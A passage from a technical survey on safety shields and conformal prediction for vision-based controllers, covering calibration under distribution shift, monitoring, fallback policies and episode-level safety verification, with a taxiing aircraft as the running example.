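Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, keep the named state variables and learn the mapping from state to image instead. One of their tasks is again to keep an aircraft near a taxiway centreline. They assume the aircraft's dynamics are known and train an image generator on 20,000 simulator images labelled with position and heading. The generator takes a state and ten numbers representing variations such as lighting, and returns a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels.

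Verification software then bounds all the states that the aircraft could reach from a given start, for every setting of the ten numbers. The method trains and verifies a controller in advance, so no shield runs during operation. If the software verifies a share *v* of N random starting states, the probability of safety from a new random start is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

$$v - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

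Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, which makes the subtraction 3 percentage points. The bound can therefore be at most 97 per cent.

Those 3 points account only for the random choice of starts. The guarantee also assumes that for every real image, some setting of the generator produces an image within a fixed distance of it. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the best setting for each test image and averaging the squared pixel errors. A low average supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the limit must hold even for the worst image, which may not be in the test set.

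### Latent safety filters

Control engineers usually call a shield that corrects proposed actions a safety filter. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute one entirely inside a world model. A classifier gives each latent state *z* a score ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the image shows a failure. The value of a latent state is then

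$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where *z′* is the next latent state after action *a*. A negative value means that the robot is heading for failure even if it always takes the best action. As in the perfect-perception calculation, danger spreads backwards from the failures to the states that lead to them. There are too many latent states for a table, so a neural network learns an approximation of V.

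The filter switches to the safest known action when the value falls below a threshold. According to Cao and Bansal (2026) in *When World Models Lie*, the user can set this threshold above zero. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets the user change what counts as a failure while the system is running, by supplying an image of the failure.

The filter judges an action by the average value of the states it could lead to, not by the probability of a doomed state. If an action leads to a state with value 1 in 95 per cent of cases and to a doomed state with value −1 in the rest, the average is 0.9, and the filter accepts the action despite the 5 per cent risk. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could replace the average with a more cautious measure.

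The paper reports 63.6 per cent fewer safety failures with the filter than with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a real robot arm, the filter also corrected a human operator who was about to spill sweets from an open bag. The paper notes that any safety assurance depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

Outside its training data, a world model can make physically impossible predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated robot entering a failure region, after which the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe state. A filter that relies on this prediction would not intervene.

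### A hazard missing from the latent state

Even within the training data, the encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state. A filter that receives only the latent state and the action must then treat both alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested how often this happens when a ball must cross a maze containing a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings.

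The study compared three designs. The first puts a safety classifier on top of an ordinary world model, the second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. For each design, the study used conformal prediction to set a threshold at which the filter should accept at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

| Design | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
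|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Labels added to its training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three designs met the 2 per cent limit to within sampling error, but the first accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. Walls caused most of the other hazards, and the filter could avoid the wall hazards without detecting the block.

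To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter decided correctly for both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs.

They also divided the latent states and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions that fell in the same cell as a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to reject all of these safe actions to block every recorded hazard. The share was 96 to 97 per cent for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate encoder. These figures fall as the cells get smaller, so they are useful for comparing encoders but are not fixed properties of them.

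The study covers one maze and one world model. Its calibration data come from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to the actions that a planner proposes.

### What named states still provide

A learned state representation avoids most of the labelling and extends shielding to failures such as spills. But the designer needs examples of actual failures, and a new camera may require retraining the whole shield instead of only the perception network.

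The larger loss is the ability to measure errors. Without true states, the designer cannot count how often the network mistakes "far left" for the centreline, put an interval around that rate or compute a prediction set of positions. Conformal prediction can still limit the share of hazards that a filter accepts, because it needs only outcomes. But as the maze shows, the overall share can be acceptable even when the encoder leaves out one kind of hazard.

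Mootz and colleagues could find the missing block because they controlled where it stood. On the taxiway, a designer could similarly photograph the "left" and "far left" positions in the same light and check whether the filter treats a left turn differently. The check requires images with known positions, though far fewer than a full observation model would need, and it reveals only omissions that the designer thought to look for.

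## Keeping the error bounds valid while the agent learns

Designers usually measure a perception network's errors once, before training starts. The agent then changes its policy thousands of times, and each change can take the aircraft to places where the network errs more often than it did on the calibration images.

Suppose the taxiing network misreads 2 per cent of frames near the centreline and 20 per cent of frames near the edge. Its average error depends on where the aircraft spends its time:

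| Share of frames near the edge | Average error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 11.0% |

If a tenth of the calibration images show the edge, the designer measures an average error of 3.8 per cent. If the agent then learns to cut corners and spends half its time near the edge, it gets a wrong reading in 11 per cent of frames. A 5 per cent limit on the average error would hold before training and fail afterwards, although the network and its error rates near the edge and elsewhere stayed the same.

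Calibration can cause such a shift too, because new prediction sets change which actions the shield allows. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. The shift can also help, as when a shield that keeps the aircraft near the centreline in 98 per cent of frames lowers the average error to 2.4 per cent.

### Separate error rates for each state

Scarbro and Mangal use a separate error rate for each true state. These rates remain valid after such a change of policy, and so do separate conformal thresholds for each state.

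This assumes that the policy does not affect which images of a state the camera takes. That assumption can fail when the bands are broad. Suppose the network misreads 10 per cent of images from the inner half of the far-left band and 30 per cent from the outer half. Calibration images spread evenly over the band give an error rate of 20 per cent, but the rate is 30 per cent for an agent that stays in the outer half. Driving faster can also raise the error rate if it blurs the images. The designer can divide the bands further or add speed to the state, but both require more labelled images.

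Deployment shift changes the true misreading rates. Scarbro and Mangal intend their intervals to guard against this as far as feasible, but an interval's width depends on the number of calibration images, not on how much the light may change. With 55 images of a state and 5 misreadings of one kind, the interval reached 31 per cent, so it would still hold if dusk raised the true rate from 9 to 25 per cent. With 550 images and the same share of misreadings, the upper limit is below 15 per cent, so the interval would not contain the 25 per cent rate. A designer who wants protection against changes in light has to widen the intervals deliberately.

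### Recalibrating, and whether the loop settles

The designer can also freeze the policy from time to time, collect labelled images with the shielded agent and recompute the bounds. The new bounds are valid for the policy and shield that produced the images. But using them changes the shield, which changes the states the agent visits.

This loop may never settle. Suppose the designer wants an average error of at most 5 per cent and can choose between a strict and a loose shield. Under the strict one, 10 per cent of frames show the edge and the error is 3.8 per cent, so the designer switches to the loose one. Half the frames then show the edge and the error rises to 11 per cent, so the designer switches back. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the loose shield breaking the limit each time even though every measurement is correct.

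*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar loop, but the uncertainty is about a person's movements instead of a camera's errors. A car plans a path past a pedestrian and keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted position. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan changes how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction. That changes the radius the car needs, which changes the plan again.

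Their method adds a margin at each update. Let *r* be the current radius and *q* the radius that conformal prediction gives for runs under the current plan. Let κ be the most that the prediction errors can grow, in metres, when the radius changes by one metre. The next radius *r′* must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

If *q* is smaller than *r*, the smallest solution is (*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ). With a current radius *r* of 2 metres, a measured requirement *q* of 1.4 metres and κ = 0.2, the next radius is 1.5 metres. Simple recalibration would set the radius to 1.4 metres, and the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan could break that bound.

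With this margin, coverage holds after every update at a chosen confidence level. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another iterative calibration method has a proof only that the loop converges under certain conditions, not that coverage holds after each policy update. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove convergence, if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, their bound on the distance to the final radius is multiplied by 2κ/(1 − κ) each round, so it halves when κ = 0.2.

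In a simulated street crossing, their method kept coverage at the 90 per cent target while the radius shrank and settled. With simple recalibration, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early rounds before recovering. This was probably because the first, very cautious plan kept the car far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted, so the data made a small radius look sufficient. In a second test, with quadcopters, κ was 0.6, so the convergence proof did not apply, but the radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. This test provides little evidence about safety, because none of the methods, including simple recalibration, led to collisions.

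In these experiments, each round's guarantee could fail with a probability of 5 per cent because of an unlucky sample, so the chance that all guarantees hold over 20 rounds may be as low as 36 per cent. Reducing the failure probability to 0.25 per cent per round would raise that chance to at least 95 per cent. With 1,000 runs per round, the share of calibration runs that may exceed the radius would fall only from 6.1 to 4.5 per cent.

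For a camera, κ is hard to bound. Having only a few actions is also a problem, because a tiny change in the policy network can switch the agent's choice from "straight" to "left". The designer can instead limit how much each update changes the action probabilities. If an update shifts at most 0.1 per cent of the probability between actions in any situation, a run of 30 steps goes differently in at most 3 per cent of cases. If the prediction sets contained the true state at every step in 98 per cent of runs before the update, they would do so in at least 95 per cent of runs after it. But with such small updates, the agent learns slowly and the designer has to recalibrate often.

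### Calibrating over whole environments

A bound that holds in every state at once holds for every policy. Dixit and colleagues construct one for a four-legged robot that crosses a room with chairs in it. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, and the method enlarges these boxes as follows:

1. Create 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs in random places.
2. Run the network from the same 2,000 sampled robot positions in each room.
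3. Find the smallest enlargement at which the boxes cover all visible chairs from every position. This is the room's score.
4. Apply conformal prediction to the 400 scores to choose one enlargement for all new rooms.

In a new room of the same kind, the boxes cover the chairs from all of these positions with a probability of at least 85 per cent. Because each room counts as one data point, this holds whichever of the positions the robot visits and however the errors within a room depend on one another. The sample is finite, so being 99 per cent confident of this coverage requires a higher target of about 89 per cent. With only 100 rooms, the target would have to be about 93 per cent.

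The method moved each side of a box outwards by about 0.75 metres. A comparison method that averaged over positions as well as rooms moved each side by only 0.05 metres. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never hit a chair with the large boxes, though it reached its goal slightly less often. In 30 real rooms, it avoided collisions in 90 per cent of trials with the large boxes and in half with the comparison method. The results with the large boxes are consistent with the 85 per cent, but thirty trials are too few to confirm it.

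Large boxes shrank a 1.8-metre gap between real chairs to about 0.4 metres. The robot recovers some of this space by combining its views. If the boxes cover the chairs from every position, the chairs must lie where the boxes overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the robot moves.

Dixit and colleagues also made the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal, which changed the robot's paths:

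| Calibration | Planner | Rooms with a missed chair | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Original | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | Changed | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | Changed | 2% | 0% |

They present this as evidence that a larger shift makes the averaged calibration less safe. More rooms did have a missed chair, although a difference of 10 points between two tests of 100 rooms may be due to chance. But collisions fell, so the robot's route apparently mattered more than the number of misses.

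For the taxiing aircraft, an environment could be one taxiway in one kind of light, photographed once in each of the 15 states. The 5,500 images in the existing study would have been enough for 366 such environments. Lasting glare would then be part of the environment, and the worst-case score would include it. But the guarantee holds only on average over environments, so an aircraft based at an airport where the bound fails may be at risk on every run. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still.

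### Reweighting old images

A designer who knows how the agent's new policy changes the mix of images can reuse the old calibration images. Weighted conformal prediction weights each image by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) states that, for such a covariate shift, the designer must know this ratio and the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same.

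Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show the centre and 100 show the edge, and the new policy spends half its time in each place. Each edge image gets a weight of 5 and each centre image a weight of 0.56. The new threshold is the score below which 95 per cent of the total weight lies, with a small correction for the new image. Because 100 images now carry half the weight, this threshold is about as uncertain as one computed from 360 unweighted images. Weighting cannot correct for states that no calibration image shows.

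On the taxiway, the relation between images and states may change as the agent learns. Suppose glare makes an aircraft on the centreline and one at the far left produce identical images. The more often the agent drives at the far left, the larger the share of these images that come from there. The assumption that this relation stays fixed therefore fails for ambiguous images. Basing the weights on the true state would avoid this problem, but separate thresholds for each state do so without any weights.

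Learning also makes the new policy depend on the old data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) named this situation feedback covariate shift. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), weights for individual samples correct for the difference between the two policies but not for this dependence. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any joint distribution of the data. The general version takes far too much computation, but they derive practical versions for several cases in which an agent collects its own data.

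Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the weights to limit the policy. They start from a policy known to be safe and cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the safe policy's. With a cap of 2, the agent may take an action at most twice as often as the safe policy would in the same situation. Using data from the safe policy, the method raises the cap step by step as long as the estimated violation rate, with a margin for the finite sample, stays within the allowed rate.

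The method requires a stationary environment, and its basic formula covers one decision at a time. Over a 30-step taxiing run, a ratio of 1.2 at each step multiplies to a weight of about 237. A few old runs with weights this large could then determine the whole estimate.

### Whether a learner seeks out the network's errors

In the cases so far, the agent has reached error-prone states only as a side effect of its driving, but learning for reward may also draw it towards them. As with the conformal shield, an agent rewarded for left turns learns to take them whenever the shield allows it, even when the shield does so only because the network missed the edge. The learning algorithm may then also reinforce whatever led to the misreading, such as approaching a junction with the sun low in front of the camera.

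The agent may get past the shield even without learning where the network's errors are, because it can keep trying. In Goodall and Belardinelli's driving simulations, the agent kept heading for a hazard after the backup policy had stopped it. If the network misses the edge in 20 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, an agent that proposes a forbidden left turn in ten frames has an 89 per cent chance of getting through at least once. With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent.

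Choosing between policies can favour errors in the same way. Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of many candidate policies and picking the most ambitious one that looks safe, because this favours policies with underestimated risk. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 10 per cent of runs, and the designer tests each in 50 runs. In nine cases out of ten, the lowest of the 20 estimates is 4 per cent or less.

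Failures could weaken the attraction, because leaving the taxiway ends the episode and any further reward. An agent that has failed often enough should learn to avoid the turn, but a good shield makes failures rare and so leaves the agent few examples to learn from. The attraction is also weaker for an agent that receives only the network's current output, because it cannot identify the frames in which the network missed the edge.

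The changed planner in the chair experiment is at best indirect evidence. A stronger pull towards the goal went with more missed chairs, but the planner did not learn from its rewards. A direct experiment would train an agent behind a shield and record the true state in every frame. Averaging the states' error rates, weighted by the share of frames the agent spends in each state, gives the error rate to expect from its visits alone. If the agent's actual error rate is clearly higher, its policy is also leading it to harder images within each state. In that case, the shield could no longer rely on separate error rates for each state.

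### Allowing for a change in the observation model

If dusk changes the error rates in every state, reweighting the old images does not help, and calibrating over environments helps only if they included dusk. Robust conformal prediction instead raises the threshold so that it holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. If new light adds at most 0.3 metres to any position error, a 1.2-metre error radius must grow to 1.5 metres. If up to 2 per cent of the images may change arbitrarily, the designer calibrates for 97 per cent coverage to keep 95 per cent.

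In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce this margin by measuring the current conditions. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility. They then calibrate on errors generated for the current value, so the margin only has to cover the difference between generated and real errors.

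They tested this in a simulated corridor with two other moving agents, training the model on five of ten conditions and testing it on all ten. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, the old calibration led to frequent collisions. The robust versions met the 90 per cent coverage target, with almost no collisions. When the vehicle replanned at every step, it avoided many collisions even where coverage had failed.

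On the taxiway, a light meter could supply the observable quantity. But Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without data or prior knowledge. For conditions without data, they rely on the most similar known conditions. They leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not limit the size of the shift. It widens the error radius after every miss and narrows it slightly after every hit. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a rule of this form:

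$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha)$$

Here *q<sub>t</sub>* is the radius, η sets the size of the adjustment, α is the target miss rate, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. If no error can exceed B, the share of misses in any W consecutive frames is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta W}$$

With α = 5 per cent and η equal to a tenth of B, the bound is 5 per cent plus 11/W. That is 42 per cent over 30 frames, and it falls to 6 per cent over 1,100 frames, which is almost two minutes at ten images a second. The rule can permit about eleven misses in a row, and these may come when the aircraft is at the edge.

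The rule also requires the true state soon after each frame. A walking robot can check its prediction of the ground by stepping on it. An aircraft would need another instrument, such as precise satellite positioning, and if that were always available, the aircraft could steer by it without the camera.

### What a monitor can detect without labels

Without true labels, a monitor can compare the current images, outputs or stated confidence with those in the calibration data. This can reveal that the images have become darker or that the network is less confident, but not whether the error rates have changed.

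In the earlier example, suppose the network reports "edge" for 80 per cent of edge frames and 2 per cent of centre frames. If 10 per cent of frames show the edge, it reports "edge" in 9.8 per cent of all frames. Two changes then have misleading effects on a monitor that tracks this figure:

| | Frames at the edge | Edge frames missed | Output "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 10% | 20% | 9.8% |
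| New policy, same light | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| New policy at dusk | 16% | 50% | 9.8% |

In the same light, the new policy triggers an alarm even though the error rates for each state still hold. At dusk, the network misses half of all edge frames, but the monitor raises no alarm because the aircraft is also at the edge more often. These mistakes happen because the monitor cannot work out both the share of edge frames and the miss rate from one observed figure.

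Checking successive outputs against how the aircraft can move provides more information. An aircraft cannot jump from the far left to the far right between two frames, so a network that reports many such jumps must be making errors. But this check misses errors that stay consistent over time, such as those from lasting glare, because the outputs then look like those of an aircraft rolling straight.

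A few labels can resolve much of this uncertainty. Suppose prediction sets should have 95 per cent coverage, and the designer obtains the true position for 100 independent frames, for instance from surveyed points along the taxiway. An alarm set to go off when 11 or more sets miss the true position would do so about 1 per cent of the time if coverage were still 95 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the time if it had fallen to 85 per cent. The labelled frames should include enough from the edge, because an average over mostly easy frames can hide a large change in coverage there.

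Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the results are independent, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate that runs once a second will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A stricter test needs more frames to detect a real change, and the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime.

### What to do on an alarm

Huang and colleagues switch to a cautious policy when uncertainty rises. In their highway simulation, a network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be, and an adaptive conformal method tracks the network's errors. If the prediction plus the error margin indicates danger, a policy trained only to avoid collisions takes over from a faster one. They also trained a third policy by reinforcement learning, which received the prediction and the error margin as inputs and had to learn when to slow down.

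All the policies trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and Huang and colleagues then tested them with higher top speeds. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The table gives the average duration and speed:

| Policy | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
| Learned response to uncertainty | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
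| Switching | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Switching kept the car driving longest in every test, partly because the car drove more slowly. The learned policy used the uncertainty signal poorly under unfamiliar conditions. It trained with the same reward for speed as the fast policy, and only in the familiar speed range. For a shield, these results favour a fixed response to alarms over a learned one.

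The switching guarantee holds only if the cautious policy eventually brings the predictor's error rate below the target. Slowing down may do this if the errors come from motion blur, but not if they come from a dirty lens. The taxiing aircraft therefore needs a fallback that does not use the camera, such as braking to a stop or handing control to a pilot. After stopping, it should resume camera steering only once the designer has removed the cause or recalibrated the network on labelled images from the new conditions.

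## Calculating and testing the safety of a whole episode

The error bounds described so far mostly cover one image or one action. To make a claim about a whole taxiing run, the designer has to combine them into a single figure and then check that figure against runs of the complete system.

### From single steps to a run

Suppose each prediction set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true state, and a run has 20 steps. The union bound adds up the 5 per cent chance of a miss at each step, which gives 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying the 95 per cent chances gives the earlier figure of 36 per cent for the whole run, but this is valid only if each set's chance is still 95 per cent when all earlier sets have contained the true state.

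| Guaranteed at each step | Guaranteed over 20 steps by adding | Guaranteed over 20 steps by multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 80% | 81.8% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 99.0% |

For the belief envelope, the figure for each step is βγ, where β is the shield's threshold and γ is the probability that an action from the perfect-perception table keeps the agent in the invariant set. If γ is 1, claiming 99 per cent safety over 20 steps requires a β of about 0.9995. If γ is 0.999, the same β supports a claim of only 97 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal tested thresholds only up to 0.95, at which the envelope shield already stopped more than a quarter of the TaxiNet runs.

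The union bound is pessimistic because it has to allow for the worst pattern of misses. If lasting glare causes all the misses, the same 5 per cent of runs may have a miss at every step, while the other 95 per cent have none. But a designer who knows only the miss rate at each step cannot rule out that the misses are spread so that every run has exactly one.

Missed states are also only one way to fail. The full calculation has three terms:

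$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{some miss}) + P(\text{failure without a miss}) + P(\text{failure in the fallback})$$

Until the first miss, the agent takes only actions allowed in the true state, so the second term is at most 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup> over *n* steps, the earlier bound for perfect perception with a risk limit of λ. The third term covers what the agent does when it is stuck. Suppose 1 per cent of 20-step runs contain a miss, λ is 0.0005, and the agent gets stuck in 10 per cent of runs, with a fallback that fails one time in 20. The bound is then 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 per cent.

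### Calibrating on whole runs

To avoid the sum over steps, the designer can treat a whole run as one data point, as Waite and colleagues did for Mountain Car. The designer records runs with the true state at every step and scores each run by its worst frame, the one where the network gave the true state the lowest probability. A threshold computed from these scores covers all frames of a new run at once, with the chosen probability.

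Coverage of 99 per cent for whole runs requires at least 99 labelled runs, just as the same coverage for single images requires at least 99 labelled images. Reaching the same coverage for whole runs by calibrating each of the 20 steps separately would require 99.95 per cent coverage at each step, which takes at least 1,999 runs.

Calibrating on whole runs also helps when errors cluster in a few runs. Suppose glare spoils 15 of 2,000 recorded runs from start to finish, and the target is 99 per cent coverage of whole runs. The threshold is then the 20th largest run score, which comes from an ordinary run. If each step is calibrated separately, its threshold is the largest score recorded at that step, which comes from a run with glare, so the prediction sets would be large in every run.

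One difficult frame can still determine the score of a whole run. Geng and colleagues describe methods that weight the steps differently, so that steps where errors are typically large get wide bounds and the others keep narrow ones.

Lindemann and colleagues work through a simple example in full. A simulated robot must be within 0.6 units of one location at step 5 and another at step 15, with at least 95 per cent probability, but has only noisy measurements of the locations. The score is the larger of the two measurement errors, so a single threshold C covers both. The planner brings the robot within 0.6 − C of each measured location. If neither error exceeds C, the robot is within 0.6 units of both true locations.

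When the calibration was repeated 500 times with new data, the threshold covered both errors in 96.3 per cent of repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7 per cent with 500 and 95.7 per cent with 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone can explain differences of up to about 2 percentage points from 95 per cent.

For the taxiing aircraft, the calibration runs must use the same policy and shield as the runs the claim covers. They must also be at least as long as those runs, because a threshold calibrated on 20-step runs does not cover a 21st step.

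### The calibration set in hand

As with single images, the 99 per cent figure is an average over calibration sets. With 99 runs, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores, so the true coverage depends on how extreme that one score is. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the probability that the coverage is below *x* is *x*<sup>99</sup>. So a given calibration set has a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>99</sup>) of giving less than 99 per cent coverage. The designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the coverage is at least 97 per cent.

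To claim 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the designer needs 299 runs and again uses the largest score, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5 per cent. Lindemann and colleagues also give two formulas that are easier to apply than this exact calculation but need many more runs. Both add a margin to the coverage target. For the same claim, one formula needs about 15,000 runs and the other, which is better suited to high coverage targets, needs about 1,700.

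A claim of this kind has two probabilities, and the designer should state both. Multiplying them gives a figure of 94 per cent for a new run, which is needlessly low because the coverage with 299 runs, averaged over calibration sets, is 99.7 per cent.

### Replacing the camera with a table

Coverage differs from the probability that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because many misses do no harm and an aircraft can leave the taxiway without a miss. Probabilistic model checking calculates the failure probability directly. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined their table of error rates, taken from a confusion matrix, with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and analysed the result with the model checker PRISM. In each cycle of the model, the true state determines the probabilities of the network's outputs, the controller chooses an action based on the output, and the aircraft moves.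 PRISM computes the probability of ever reaching an error state.

A version with heading alone is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the controller steers right when the network returns "left", left when it returns "right", and otherwise goes straight. As before, the aircraft makes the chosen movement with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. By TaxiNet's error rates, the network returns "left" for 30.4 per cent of images from an aircraft that points straight ahead. That aircraft therefore ends up turned right with probability 0.304 × 0.9 + 0.696 × 0.05, or 31 per cent. The other entries follow in the same way, and an aircraft fails if it turns further from a heading that is already turned:

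| True heading | Next: straight | Next: left | Next: right | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 62.4% | 6.8% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Turned left | 86.3% | 8.7% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Turned right | 48.9% | 0% | 37.0% | 14.1% |

Applying this table 20 times, starting from a straight heading, gives a failure probability of 61 per cent. With perfect perception it would be 9 per cent, all from unintended movements. These numbers come from combining two studies with an invented controller, so they illustrate the method but don't measure the safety of a real aircraft.

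To include a shield, the designer adds the shield's input to the model's state. Scarbro and colleagues did this with prediction sets, and PRISM took at most about 1.5 seconds per query for runs of 30 steps. Assuming the agent always takes the worst allowed action, they calculated the highest probabilities of failing and of getting stuck, and the lowest probability of success. Each figure may come from a different policy, so the three need not add up to 100 per cent. Belief-based shields are harder to check because the model would have to include every possible belief.

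The confusion matrix counts a finite number of samples, so the failure probability calculated from it is uncertain too. Păsăreanu and colleagues experimented with FACT, a tool that computes a confidence interval for that probability from the counts and the model.

### Checking the table against new data

A failure probability calculated at one airport may not apply at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a way to check whether it does before deployment. The designer first builds a model with intervals around the transition probabilities, and a model checker finds the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. The designer then records runs in the new environment and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that its transition probabilities lie within those intervals.

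Suppose the old interval for mistaking "far left" for the centreline runs from 0 to 15.3 per cent. In the new environment, the network makes this mistake in 10 of 100 far-left images. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the new rate has a 92 per cent probability of lying within the old interval. With 20 mistakes, the probability would be about 9 per cent. For the whole model, every entry must lie within its interval, so the probability is usually lower than for any single entry.

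An ordinary significance test would show only that the two environments differ, even if the difference is small enough for the intervals to cover. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit, but they also raise the calculated failure probability. In tests on Mountain Car and a synthetic waypoint-following task, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. If the fit is poor, the aircraft may still be safe in the new environment, because the new rates may be better than the old ones, but the designer has to repeat the safety calculation. A designer with a separate table for each environmental condition, like those of Watson and colleagues, may have to repeat only the part that has changed.

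### Counting runs

Model checking relies on every assumption in the table, including that errors in successive frames are independent. Simulated runs that draw their outputs from the same table make the same assumptions, so even a million of them would not reveal the effect of lasting glare. The designer therefore also has to test the complete system on sequences of real images.

If 200 independent runs end without a failure, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 200 less than 5 per cent of the time. Stronger claims take many more runs:

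| Failure rate below | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The designer must choose the number of runs in advance. Adding runs until the result looks good enough would make the stated confidence too high.

Comparing two shields also takes more runs than the published tests used. A designer needs about 2,300 runs with each shield to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent.

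A failure rate means little without the rates at which runs get stuck and finish, because a shield can prevent failures by stopping every run, as one did in Refuel. The designer should also report how many steps the agent spent moving. If every run stops after two steps, 200 runs contain 400 steps of driving, compared with 6,000 if every run lasts the full 30 steps.

Tests should include the least favourable observation models that the calibration data permit. The search by Scarbro and Mangal runs each candidate five times, so it could easily overlook such a model. A model that causes failure in 30 per cent of runs has a 17 per cent chance of causing none in five. If the system is small enough, a model checker for interval models can calculate the worst case.

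### Certified bounds and observed rates

Scarbro and Mangal compare their certified bound with the results of 200 runs for each setting of the envelope shield. In the table, "no failure" includes runs that got stuck.

| Task and threshold | Certified | No failure, random model | No failure, worst-case model | Completed, random model | Completed, worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, β = 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
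| TaxiNet, β = 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| TaxiNet, β = 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Obstacle, β = 0.95 | 27.7% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

The observed rates are far above the certified ones. The bound assumes that every action has only the minimum permitted probability of being safe, and that every wrong action takes the agent out of the invariant set. In practice, many allowed actions are safer than that, and a wrong one often does no lasting harm.

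In Obstacle, the agent completed only 14 per cent of runs, although the certified lower bound on safety was 27.7 per cent. Both figures can be correct because an agent that stops inside the invariant set counts as safe without completing the run. A reader could mistake the bound for a guarantee that at least 27.7 per cent of runs will succeed.

The bound is also a poor guide to which setting is best. In TaxiNet, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 almost tripled the bound, but with random models the share of runs without a failure did not rise.

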